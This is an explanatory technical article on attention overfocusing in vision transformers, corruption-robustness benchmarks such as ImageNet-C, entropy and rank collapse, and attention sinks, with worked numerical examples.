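# Attention Overfocusing in Vision Transformers and Robustness to Image Corruptions

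## How vision transformers attend to images and how corruption robustness is measured

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that cuts an image into small square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and passes information between the vectors through an operation called self-attention. ViTs can identify the main object in a photograph or label every pixel of a street scene, but their accuracy drops when noise, blur, fog or heavy compression degrades the image. Guo, Stutz and Schiele (2023), in *Robustifying Token Attention for Vision Transformers*, traced part of that drop to token overfocusing, their term for attention that concentrates on the same few patches for nearly every part of the image.

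### From pixels to tokens

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, where its units are words or pieces of words. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied it to images with as few changes as possible, using square patches of the image as the units. An image of $H$ by $W$ pixels, cut into patches of $P$ by $P$ pixels, gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches. The usual input of 224 by 224 pixels, with patches of 16 by 16, gives a grid of 14 by 14, so $N = 196$.

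Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, because every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. A learned linear map converts these numbers into a vector of fixed length, and the network adds a second learned vector that encodes the patch's position in the image. The sum is a token, and each of the 196 tokens initially represents about half a percent of the image.

Many ViTs add a class token, which doesn't correspond to any patch, and feed its final state to the classifier. Others omit it and average the final patch tokens instead. The tokens pass through a stack of layers, twelve in the original ViT-Base. Each layer consists of self-attention, which moves information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network, which processes each token separately.

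### Queries, keys, values and softmax

In self-attention, the network multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value vector. The match between the query of token $i$ and the key of token $j$ determines how much token $j$ contributes to token $i$, and the value of token $j$ is the content it contributes.

The measure of the match is a dot product, divided by the square root of the vectors' length $d$. This scaled score is the logit, $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}$. A function called softmax turns the logits of token $i$ into positive weights that sum to 1, and the output for token $i$ is the weighted sum of all the values:

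$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} \exp(s_{ik})}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j=1}^{N} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

Suppose an image has only four tokens, with vectors of length 64, and the dot products of token 1's query with the four keys are 16, 8, 0 and −8. Dividing these by √64 = 8 gives logits of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 1.00 and 0.37, which sum to 11.48. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives attention weights of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03.

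Softmax magnifies differences between logits. If the first logit rises from 2 to 4, the first weight rises from 0.64 to 0.93. Without the division by 8, the first token would receive more than 99.9% of the row's attention weight. Vaswani and colleagues introduced this scaling because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and large logits push softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish and training stalls.

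Since the weights in a row must sum to 1, increasing one token's weight reduces the total left for the others. *Understanding The Robustness in Vision Transformers* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a competition that promotes the selection of particular tokens. With 196 tokens, even attention would give each a weight of about 0.005. For one token to have a weight of 0.5 while the others share the rest equally, its logit must exceed theirs by ln 195, or about 5.3.

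Each layer runs several attention computations, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own learned matrices and attention weights. ViT-Base has twelve heads per layer, each working with vectors of length 64. The layer joins the heads' outputs end to end and multiplies the result by another learned matrix.

The layer then adds the result to the vector that the token already had. This shortcut is the residual connection. If $z$ stands for the tokens entering the layer, the two parts compute

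$$z' = z + \text{Attention}(\text{Norm}(z)), \qquad z'' = z' + \text{FeedForward}(\text{Norm}(z'))$$

where Norm rescales each vector to a standard range. A token that no other token attends to therefore still carries its own content into the next layer, where another head may pick it up. The attention weights describe what tokens take from one another in a single layer. What each token keeps through the shortcut does not appear in them.

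### Reading an attention map

The weights of one head form an $N$ by $N$ table called the attention map. The map below uses invented numbers, and its first row is the one computed above.

| Output token | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
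| 4 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| Column total | 2.72 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 4.00 |

Row $i$ shows how output token $i$ divides its attention among the input tokens, and column $j$ shows how much attention input token $j$ receives from each output token. Softmax makes every row sum to 1. The column sums average 1 but can vary, and a single column could in principle sum to $N$. Here the first column sums to 2.72 out of a possible 4.

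Researchers usually draw the map as a heat map, with stronger colours for larger weights. A column like the first one shows up as a vertical line. If each token attended mostly to itself, the line would run along the diagonal instead. Guo and colleagues average the attention in a network's last layer over the heads and print the results as 196 by 196 maps, which show prominent vertical lines.

### ImageNet-C and the mean corruption error

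ImageNet is the standard collection for image classification, with about 1.3 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 classes. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by damaging its validation images with 15 algorithms, which fall into four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise;
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur;
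- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness;
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each of the 15 corruptions is applied at five severities to 50,000 validation images, which makes 3.75 million test images, according to *Improving the robustness of ImageNet classifiers using elements of human visual cognition* (2019). Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these corruptions, since the benchmark should measure how well a network handles corruptions it was not trained on. The benchmark measures average performance over common corruptions, whereas adversarial robustness is worst-case performance over small changes that an attacker tailors to the network.

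A plain average of the error rates would be hard to interpret, because some corruptions destroy far more information than others. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by the errors of a fixed reference network, AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. Let $E_{s,c}$ be the share of images that a network misclassifies under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error (CE) for $c$, and the mean corruption error (mCE) over all 15, are

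$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}, \qquad \text{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15} \text{CE}_c$$

Both appear as percentages, and lower is better. AlexNet scores 100 by construction, and a weaker network can score above 100.

Suppose a network misclassifies 20, 25, 32, 43 and 58% of images under Gaussian noise at severities 1 to 5, for a total of 178. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) lists AlexNet's average error under Gaussian noise as 88.6%, so its five errors add up to about 443. The network's corruption error for Gaussian noise is therefore 178/443, or 40.2%. The mCE is the average of this figure and the corruption errors for the other fourteen corruption types.

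A corruption error expresses a network's error rate as a percentage of AlexNet's, so it should not be read as the share of images misclassified. Guo and colleagues list all 15 corruption errors for FAN-B-Hybrid, the network they used in most of their experiments, and the average is 46.2. The corruption error is 40.1 for Gaussian noise and 51.9 for JPEG compression. Multiplying these percentages by AlexNet's error rates, 88.6% and 60.7%, gives raw error rates of roughly 36% and 31%. FAN-B-Hybrid misclassifies fewer of the JPEG images but gets a worse score on them, because AlexNet also makes far fewer mistakes on those images.

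The mCE also reflects both a network's accuracy on clean images and how much accuracy it loses under corruption. Hendrycks and Dietterich separate the two with a relative mCE, which subtracts the clean error from each term in the numerator and denominator. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, has an mCE of 76.7 and a relative mCE of 105.0. It makes fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images, but its accuracy drops further from its clean level than AlexNet's does. Zhou and colleagues use a simpler measure, the retention rate, which is accuracy on ImageNet-C divided by accuracy on clean images. FAN-B-Hybrid scores 83.9% on clean images and 66.4% on ImageNet-C, a retention rate of 79.1%.

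Small differences in mCE between papers deserve some caution. Guo and colleagues report an mCE of 46.2 for FAN-B-Hybrid in one table and 46.1 in others, while Zhou and colleagues, who designed the network, report 45.2. Training can also affect mCE. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, using the training recipe of a later model, DeiT, cut the mCE of a small ViT from 63.5 to 57.1 without changing its attention mechanism.

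### The other benchmarks

ImageNet-P, also by Hendrycks and Dietterich, turns each validation image into a sequence of slightly altered frames and measures how often the predicted class flips. Averaging these flip rates, again relative to AlexNet, gives the mean flip rate (mFR), where lower is better. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) introduced ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen because a standard classifier gets them wrong. ImageNet-R, from *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), has 30,000 artistic renditions, such as cartoons, of objects from 200 ImageNet classes.

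The remaining two datasets test semantic segmentation, the task of assigning a class to every pixel. Cityscapes-C applies 16 synthetic corruptions to Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. *ACDC* (2021) contains real driving scenes recorded in Switzerland in fog, at night, in rain and in snow, together with images of the same places in normal conditions. Both use mean intersection over union (mIoU), where higher scores are better. For each class, the area where the predicted and true regions overlap is divided by the total area they cover together, and the results are averaged over classes.

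### Four architectures

DeiT has the same architecture as the original ViT but is trained differently. In *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020) showed that ImageNet alone is enough to train it, whereas the first ViTs needed up to 300 million images to perform at their best. DeiT can also include an extra token that learns to match the predictions of a second, already trained network.

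*Swin Transformer* (2021) limits attention to small, non-overlapping windows and shifts them between layers so that information can cross window borders.

Mao, Qi and colleagues (2021) introduced the Robust Vision Transformer (RVT) in *Towards Robust Vision Transformer*. They tested the parts of existing ViTs one by one and kept those that improved robustness, including convolutions in the patch-embedding step and the feed-forward networks, and averaging over tokens instead of using a class token.

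The fully attentional network (FAN) of Zhou and colleagues applies attention between tokens, then a second kind of attention that reweights the channels, which are the individual components of the token vectors. The "Hybrid" versions use convolutions in their first two stages.

Guo and colleagues gave these figures for the Base size of each in 2023:

| Network | Clean ImageNet accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C mCE (lower is better) |
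|---|---|---|
| DeiT-B | 82.0 | 48.5 |
| Swin-B | 83.4 | 54.4 |
| RVT-B | 82.6 | 46.8 |
| FAN-B-Hybrid | 83.9 | 46.1 |

Swin-B performs better than DeiT-B on clean images but clearly worse on corrupted ones. Zhou and colleagues suggest that Swin's attention windows cause this, because softmax distributes all of the attention within a window even when the window contains nothing useful, so unimportant tokens receive it.

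ViTs cope well with corruption compared with older networks. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) trained a small DeiT and a ResNet-50 of similar size with the same recipe, then corrupted whole images at the highest severity. Of the images that both networks had classified correctly when clean, DeiT misclassified 38.9% after corruption, compared with 49.8% for ResNet-50. The dispute over overfocusing is about the errors that ViTs still make.

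### The four claims

Guo and colleagues' case that overfocusing accounts for some of those errors breaks down into four claims, and each needs evidence of its own.

1. Attention concentrates on a few tokens, and nearly all output tokens share the same few. In the attention map, a handful of columns hold most of the weight.
2. Corruption changes which tokens these are. Adding Gaussian noise to an image can move the vertical lines to entirely different columns.
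3. The change causes errors. The network misclassifies the corrupted image at least partly because its attention has moved, over and above the information that the noise itself destroyed.
4. Spreading attention makes the network more robust. If more tokens contribute, and different output tokens draw on different inputs, accuracy on corrupted images rises.

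## What token overfocusing is and how to detect it

Guo and colleagues define token overfocusing informally, by the vertical lines in the attention map. These lines appear when each row concentrates its weight on a few tokens and those tokens are similar across rows. They give no thresholds for how few tokens, how much weight or how much similarity between rows makes a network overfocused.

An attention map can have concentrated rows or matching rows without having both. If every token attends only to itself, each row is as concentrated as possible, but no two rows match. The rows all match when every token attends equally to all tokens, but then none is concentrated.

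### Three small maps

With four tokens, the extreme cases look like this:

$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\1&0&0&0\\1&0&0&0\\1&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{one column}}\qquad \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}.25&.25&.25&.25\\.25&.25&.25&.25\\.25&.25&.25&.25\\.25&.25&.25&.25\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{uniform}}\qquad \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0\\0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{diagonal}}$$

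Softmax never produces an exact zero, so real maps can only approach the first and the last.

Row entropy measures how widely a row spreads its weight. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026) divides it by its largest possible value, $\ln N$, so that maps of different sizes are comparable:

$$H_i = -\frac{1}{\ln N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} A_{ij}\ln A_{ij}$$

The result is 0 when one token receives all the attention and 1 when all tokens receive the same amount. The column share of token $j$ is the fraction of all attention in the map that goes to that token, calculated as its column total divided by $N$. Row similarity is the average cosine similarity between pairs of rows. The cosine similarity of two rows is their dot product divided by the product of their Euclidean lengths. It equals 1 for identical rows and 0 for rows that have no attended token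 in common.

Each row of the uniform map has entropy −4 × 0.25 × ln 0.25 = ln 4, which becomes 1 after dividing by ln 4. Any two rows have a dot product of 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, and each row has length 0.5, so their cosine similarity is 0.25 / (0.5 × 0.5) = 1. The table gives the results for all three maps and for the invented map in the previous section.

| Map | Mean row entropy | Largest column share | Row similarity |
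|---|---|---|---|
| One column | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Uniform | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Diagonal | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Invented example | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.98 |

Overfocusing requires both low entropy and high row similarity. Neither is enough to identify it alone, because the diagonal map also has low entropy and the uniform map has the highest possible row similarity.

The largest column share separates the one-column map from the other two, but it works less well when attention is concentrated on several tokens. Suppose every row of a 196-token map divides its weight equally among the same five tokens. The largest column share is then only 20%, although the map is overfocused. The sum of the five largest shares detects this case, because it is 100% in the overfocused map and 5/196, or 2.6%, in a uniform or diagonal one.

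When there are many tokens, entropy can also make attention look more even than it is. For example, if a row gives half its weight to one of 196 tokens and divides the rest evenly among the others, its normalised entropy is 0.63, even though that one token has 195 times the weight of any other.

The advice to "spread attention" can therefore mean two things, and a method that does one may not do the other. The first is spreading the weight within each row, which raises entropy and moves the map towards the uniform one, where every token draws on the same average. The second is making the rows put their weight on different tokens, which lowers row similarity and can lead to the diagonal map, whose entropy is as low as the overfocused map's.

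### Concentration and agreement in trained networks

Trained networks also show the two properties separately. *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of training a ViT-B without labels. Contrastive learning (MoCo v3) trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered versions of one image, while masked image modelling (SimMIM) trains it to fill in hidden patches.

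In the later layers of the contrastive network, output tokens in different parts of the image had almost identical attention maps, and this held across heads. Park and colleagues call this "an attention collapse into homogeneity". The shared map followed the shape of the whole object, so the tokens' maps were similar even though they were not concentrated on a few patches. In the SimMIM network, different output tokens attended to different, mostly nearby, areas.

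Park and colleagues measured the difference on ImageNet validation images with normalised mutual information (NMI), which expresses how strongly the choice of input token depends on the output token. Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026), in *Growing to See*, write it in terms of the average row $\bar{A}$ and the entropy $\mathcal{H}$ before division by $\ln N$:

$$\text{NMI} = \frac{\mathcal{H}(\bar{A}) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathcal{H}(A_i)}{\sqrt{\ln N \cdot \mathcal{H}(\bar{A})}}$$

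For the diagonal map, the average row is uniform and each row has zero entropy, so the NMI is ln 4 / ln 4 = 1. The NMI is 0 whenever all rows are identical, whether they concentrate on one token or cover the whole image. A low NMI therefore indicates overfocusing only if entropy is also low.

Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues computed entropy and NMI on 12,419 ImageNet images, for networks that they had deepened in steps during training by copying layers. In one of these, a masked autoencoder (another network trained to fill in hidden patches), both quantities followed a cycle that repeated every four layers. The first layer of each cycle had high entropy and low NMI, so its attention tended towards the uniform map. Entropy was lowest and NMI highest in the third layer, where attention tended towards the diagonal map. Low entropy in that network therefore occurred where rows differed from one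 another, which is the opposite of overfocusing.

Park and colleagues also added random noise of different spatial frequencies to the images. High-frequency noise, which affects fine detail, reduced the SimMIM network's accuracy more than the contrastive network's. The contrastive network, whose rows agreed more, was therefore more robust to this noise. Attention may not explain the difference, because the SimMIM network also relied more on texture, which fine noise destroys. Still, the result is evidence against treating agreement between rows as harmful in itself.

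### The evidence that overfocusing occurs

Guo and colleagues' main evidence is the heat map of FAN-B-Hybrid's last layer. They also cite attention maps that other groups published earlier, which show a few strongly attended tokens in middle and deep layers.

Guo, Stutz and Schiele trace the lines through the network's 16 attention layers in *Supplementary Materials for “Robustifying Token Attention for Vision Transformers”*. The lines become more obvious from about layer 7 to layer 16, and the deep layers all favour the same tokens. In the main paper, they call overfocusing "not severe" in the first 30% of layers.

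The pattern is stronger in RVT-B than in FAN-B-Hybrid. RVT-B's last layer often relies on fewer than five of the 196 tokens for a standard image.

The pattern looks weaker in a segmentation network built on FAN-B-Hybrid, where more tokens receive substantial attention. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of tokens. A street scene of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, cut into 16-by-16 patches, has 8,192 tokens. Five bright columns in a classification map of 196 tokens are the same proportion as 209 in a segmentation map of that size, so a segmentation map with dozens could still be more concentrated relative to its size. There is no agreed measure of overfocusing, so this comparison relies on how the heat maps look.

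All these observations come from heat maps of example images. Guo and colleagues state that overfocusing is present throughout ImageNet, but neither of the two quantities they report for the whole dataset measures it. One is attention stability, the similarity between the attention maps of a clean image and its corrupted copy. The other is the similarity between heads in the same layer, which averages 0.63 for FAN-B-Hybrid and 0.27 for the version they trained to attend more diversely.

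A head similarity of 0.63 fits their description of heads that share their most important tokens. It doesn't establish that the heads concentrate on few tokens, since two heads with uniform attention would have a similarity of 1. Measuring row entropy, column shares and row similarity over the full validation set would test this directly.

Most of the heat maps average the heads, which can make the concentration within each head much harder to see. If eight heads each put all their weight on a different token, the averaged map has eight columns with a weight of 0.125 each. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) modified the training of DINOv2, a network that learns without labels, and computed entropy before and after averaging the heads. The modified network's individual heads had lower entropy than the original's, but its averaged attention had high entropy because the heads covered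 different parts of the image.

Averaging across heads can therefore hide concentration, but it can't create a bright column, because a column with an average weight of 0.5 must have at least that weight in one or more heads. So the vertical lines that Guo and colleagues show are real for those images, but it's still unclear how typical the images are.

The training penalty they propose ignores any attention weight below $2/N$, or about 0.01 for 196 tokens. They chose this cutoff because it gave the best results on ImageNet-C, not to define where overfocusing begins.

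More recent evidence comes from a small standard ViT that van der Wal, Strisciuglio and Azzopardi (2026) trained on ImageNet as the baseline for a new attention rule in *Inhibited Self-Attention*. The attention logits in its last layer had a wide distribution, which makes softmax put most of the weight on a few tokens.

For example, doubling all the logits in the first row of the invented map lowers the row's entropy from 0.95 to 0.46 before normalisation. Widely spread logits explain concentration within rows but don't determine whether the rows agree, so this result supports only half of the definition.

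### Entropy collapse during training

Attention can also become so concentrated during training that training fails. In *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023) tracked row entropy during training, averaged over tokens, heads and images. When they doubled the learning rate of a well-tuned ViT, the entropy fell to nearly zero and training diverged. They call extremely low entropy "entropy collapse" and found it alongside unstable training in vision, translation and speech recognition.

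To test for a causal link, they trained a ViT-B on ImageNet and multiplied all its logits by ten during training. Doing this at epoch 10, while the learning rate was still rising to its full value, sharply lowered the first layer's entropy and made training unstable. When they did it at epoch 50, the entropy fell less and the network recovered, but its final accuracy was lower than that of a network trained without the change.

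Large query and key weights produce large logits, so their remedy limits how fast the weight matrices can grow. They trained an ordinary ViT-B with eight combinations of learning rate, batch size and warm-up, and seven diverged. With the remedy, all eight converged, with an average accuracy of 81.4%.

Entropy collapse happens during training, whereas Guo and colleagues describe overfocusing in trained networks that classify clean images well. The definition of entropy collapse also involves only how concentrated attention is, while overfocusing also involves agreement between rows. Zhai and colleagues add that the attention matrix keeps a high rank during entropy collapse. The rank of a matrix is the size of the largest set of its rows in which no row can be obtained by combining the others. It is 4 for the diagonal map above, but only 1 for the one-column and uniform maps.

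*Taming Transformer Without Using Learning Rate Warmup* (2025) reports both forms of collapse. It calls the collapse "benign" when the attention map is sparse but not low-rank, as in the diagonal map, and "malignant" when the map is both sparse and low-rank, as in the one-column map. Training usually crashed after a malignant collapse. An overfocused map resembles the malignant form, but FAN-B-Hybrid trained successfully, so the resemblance does not prove that the network has the same fault. Guo and colleagues do not report the entropies that would show how close the network comes to malignant collapse.

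### Oversmoothing and rank collapse

In oversmoothing, the token vectors themselves become more alike as they pass through the layers. In the extreme case, called rank collapse, all tokens become identical.

*Attention is Not All You Need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) proved that this happens very quickly in a network made only of attention layers, provided its weights are small enough. The paper measured how far the tokens differ from one shared vector and found that each layer roughly cubes this difference once it is small. Ignoring constants, a difference of 0.1 becomes 0.001 after one layer and 0.000000001 after two. The process reinforces itself because similar tokens have similar queries and therefore similar attention rows, which make the tokens still more similar. Residual connections counteract the collapse, and feed-forward networks slow it down.

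Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2022) proved a related result for any attention map that softmax can produce, in *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis*. Applying such a map repeatedly removes the differences between tokens and leaves only the component they share. This makes the map a low-pass filter, the kind of operation that blurs an image. The theorem holds whether attention is concentrated or even.

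Of the three small maps, only the diagonal one gives each token a different attention output. With the one-column map, every token receives the value vector of token 1, and with the uniform map, every token receives the average of all four value vectors.

However, tokens can remain different even when attention gives them identical outputs. The residual connection adds the output to each token, and adding the same vector to two tokens leaves the difference between them unchanged. Park and colleagues observed this in the contrastive network, where attention shifted all the tokens of an image together. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) likewise notes that an attention sink, a token that many others attend to, can send the same vector to every token without pulling them towards their mean.

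Complete oversmoothing rules out overfocusing. If all tokens are identical, their keys are too, so every logit in a row has the same value and softmax returns a uniform map. *DeepViT* (2021) found nearly uniform attention in the deep layers of a ViT, but used the term "attention collapse" for a different pattern, in which successive layers have almost the same attention map.

Real networks vary in how much they oversmooth. *Vision Transformers with Patch Diversification* (2021) reports that the cosine similarity between patch tokens rises markedly in late layers. *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing* (2024) found a tendency to oversmooth in four ImageNet networks, including ViT-B and DeiT-B. In a tiny ViT trained on the small-image dataset CIFAR, however, it found that tokens became less smooth with depth. Smoothing is not always a fault, and *Laplacian Heads Improve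 Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations* (2026) proposes attention heads that smooth the tokens on purpose.

*Self-attention Networks Localize When QK-eigenspectrum Concentrates* (2024) argues that a suitable combination of query and key weights can prevent both entropy collapse and rank collapse. These goals seem to call for opposite changes because, as the paper points out, preventing entropy collapse favours uniform mixing, while preventing rank collapse requires tokens to stay different. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) also treats the two collapses as distinct, and derives both from a single theory of networks at the start of training.

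They also respond differently to repair. According to *Force without transmission* (2026), adding a suitable term to the training loss can reverse entropy collapse. The paper also tested rank collapse by weakening the residual connections of small transformers until the tokens collapsed, then continuing training with loss terms meant to separate them again. None of these terms reversed the collapse.

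## Why attention concentrates on particular tokens

Attention sinks are tokens that draw a disproportionate share of attention from many others. They appear as vertical lines in an attention map, the same pattern Guo and colleagues use to identify overfocusing. Sinks also occur in language models. In LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token of the text often receives the most attention in 98% of the heads, as Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies.

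Su and colleagues define a sink as a token that attracts extreme attention while carrying little information. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* defines a sink by attention alone, so the token may or may not be informative. Under this definition, token $s$ is a sink for a set of output tokens if each of them gives it at least $1-\varepsilon$ of its attention, where $\varepsilon$ is a chosen tolerance.

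### Weight that has to go somewhere

Softmax makes each row of attention weights sum to 1, so a head must distribute the full weight even when it has nothing useful to add to a token. Spreading the weight evenly would add the average of all the value vectors, which is rarely zero, and the residual connection would carry that average into the next layer.

An attention head can leave the output token almost unchanged by putting nearly all its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero, because the weighted sum is then also close to zero. This idea is older than research on attention sinks. A 2019 analysis of the language model BERT found that many heads attended almost entirely to a separator symbol, and suggested that they did so when their function did not apply to the current word.

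Many tokens may also attend to one token because its content is useful to all of them, which produces the same line in the attention map. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* therefore distinguishes two functions. A null sink has a value vector near zero, so attending to it adds almost nothing. The paper calls this "adaptive NOP", after the processor instruction that does nothing. A broadcast sink has a sizeable value vector and adds a shared component to every token that attends to it.

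### Telling null and broadcast sinks apart

Let $o_i$ be a head's output for token $i$. It consists of the sink's contribution and everyone else's:

$$o_i = A_{is}v_s + \sum_{j \ne s} A_{ij}v_j$$

If the sink receives at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the attention, the other tokens share at most $\varepsilon$. Their combined contribution cannot be longer than $\varepsilon V_{\max}$, where $V_{\max}$ is the length of the longest value vector. If the total output is no longer than some small $\delta$, the sink's contribution can be at most $\delta + \varepsilon V_{\max}$ long, because the other tokens could not cancel anything more. Dividing by the sink's weight gives a limit on the length, or norm, of its value vector:

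$$\lVert v_s \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \varepsilon V_{\max}}{1-\varepsilon}$$

A near-zero output implies a near-zero sink value only when attention is strongly concentrated on the sink. If the sink receives at least 95% of the attention, the output has length at most 0.1, and the longest value vector has length 8, then the sink's value has length at most (0.1 + 0.05 × 8) / 0.95 = 0.53, less than 7% of the longest. If the sink receives only half the attention, the limit rises to (0.1 + 0.5 × 8) / 0.5 = 8.2. This is above the maximum length of 8, so the sink's value could be any length, because the other tokens have enough weight to cancel it.

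For a broadcast sink, the telltale sign is the structure of the output. If $O$ is the matrix whose rows are the head's outputs, and $a_s$ is the sink's column in the attention map, then

$$O \approx a_s v_s^{\top}$$

When tokens give most of their attention to the same sink token, each row of the attention output is approximately a multiple of the sink's value vector, so the output matrix is close to rank one. For example, if three tokens give 0.90, 0.95 and 0.92 of their attention to a sink with the value (4, −2), the sink contributes (3.60, −1.80), (3.80, −1.90) and (3.68, −1.84) to their outputs, all in the same direction. Each of these contributions has a length of at least 4.0. If no value vector is longer than 5, the remaining attention can shift each output by at most 0.1 × 5 = 0.5.

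Real outputs are never exactly rank one, so the paper measures their stable rank, which is the sum of the matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. It equals 1 when all rows are multiples of one vector and rises as the rows spread over more directions.

### Two tasks that produce sinks

The researchers behind this distinction first trained very small transformers on random vectors, using tasks whose solutions they knew.

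The null task used a single attention head and 32 tokens. The correct output was the input itself for some tokens, so attention had to add nothing, and zero for the others, so attention had to cancel the input. Token 0 had no target and was available as a sink. After training, the tokens that needed no update gave token 0 99.3% of their attention, and the others gave it 1.2%. Token 0's value vector had a length of 0.063, versus an average of 7.872 for ordinary tokens.

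In the broadcast task, a two-layer network had to find the token that pointed furthest in a fixed direction, then add a rotated copy of it to every position. In the second layer, the correct source token received 96.7% of the attention on average.

The researchers then altered the trained networks by changing either the sink's value, with the attention weights held fixed, or the attention given to the sink. The table gives the mean squared error on each task.

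| Change | Null task | Broadcast task, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.019 | 0.048 |
| Set the sink's value to zero | 0.019 | 3.073 |
| Use the sink value from another example | 0.019 | 1.949 |
| Use an ordinary token's value from another example | 0.500 | 2.013 |
| Remove attention to the sink | 0.144 | 2.269 |

Erasing the null sink's value made no difference, but without the sink itself, tokens had to attend to ordinary values and received updates they should not have had.

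In the broadcast task, replacing the sink's value with either another example's sink value or an ordinary token's value caused errors of similar size, but for different reasons. With the other example's sink value, the network added that example's source vector to every token. Its error against the correct answer for that source vector fell from 1.914 to 0.230, whereas an ordinary token's value raised this error to 2.123. The sink's value therefore carried the specific content that the network was distributing.

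The first layer also had a sink, and setting its value to zero raised the task error to 4.365. Yet replacing that value with the one from another example barely transferred that example's content, which suggests that a sink can be essential to a computation without carrying the information that reaches the output.

### Sinks in DINOv2 and OpenCLIP

*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* applies the same measures to large trained networks. In the Large and Giant versions of DINOv2, and in OpenCLIP-L, which learned to match images with captions, the main sink shifts from the class token in the early layers to patch tokens in the deeper layers. EVA Giant and OpenAI's original CLIP show the same shift, though it is weaker in CLIP.

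Only some heads have attention sinks. In DINOv2-L, some heads concentrate on one token for nearly 80% of images, while others in the same layer never do.

DINOv2-G contains both null sinks and broadcasting sinks. One group, mostly in early and middle layers, has value vectors less than 0.2 times the usual length, as expected of null sinks. Another group, mostly in deeper layers, has value vectors of ordinary length and produces updates of approximately rank one, which is consistent with broadcasting.

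Interventions support this classification. Zeroing the value of a null-like sink, or replacing it with another image's sink value, hardly changed the final patch representations. Inserting an ordinary value or removing attention to the sink changed them much more. Even zeroing the value was disruptive for the broadcast-like sinks.

However, replacing a broadcast-like sink's value with one from another image had a much smaller effect than replacing it with an ordinary value. The shared component was therefore largely the same across images, and in the heads tested, these sinks acted more like a constant that the network adds to every token than a source of information about the particular image. The toy broadcast task does not represent them well in this respect.

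Skipping entire heads with null sinks should also do little harm. *Analysis of Attention in Video Diffusion Transformers* (2025) reports a similar result for networks that generate video. Skipping all the sink heads preserved the quality of an example video, while skipping the same number of other heads, chosen at random, degraded it.

If null sinks exist because softmax gives a head no way to switch off, adding one should remove them. The Harvard group that distinguished null sinks from broadcast sinks tested this by training ViT-L networks with and without a gate that can scale attention outputs towards zero. They counted a sink wherever at least 90% of the output tokens gave one token at least half of their attention. With the gate, null sinks fell from 0.25 per image to 0.00, as the explanation predicts, but broadcast sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80.

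The fall in null sinks depends on that counting rule. When a sink counted only if every output token gave it at least half of its attention, the network without a gate had just 0.02 null sinks per image to begin with. The rise in broadcast sinks appeared under both rules. Each figure comes from a single training run.

### High-norm tokens in background patches

Work on sinks in vision transformers grew out of a related discovery in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023), which traced bright spots in attention maps to tokens whose final vectors had norms about ten times as large as the others. In DINOv2-g, 2.37% of tokens had a norm above 150, while most were below 100. These high-norm tokens first stood out around layer 15 of 40, and they appeared only after a third of training.

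The high-norm tokens lay mostly in uniform background areas, on patches that closely resembled their neighbours. Darcet and colleagues trained linear classifiers on single tokens to find out what information they contained. The classifiers predicted a token's position in the image with 22.8% accuracy from high-norm tokens, compared with 41.7% from ordinary ones. But high-norm tokens were far better for identifying the type of aircraft in a photograph, at 79.1% compared with 17.1%. On ImageNet the advantage was smaller, at 69.0% compared with 65.8%.

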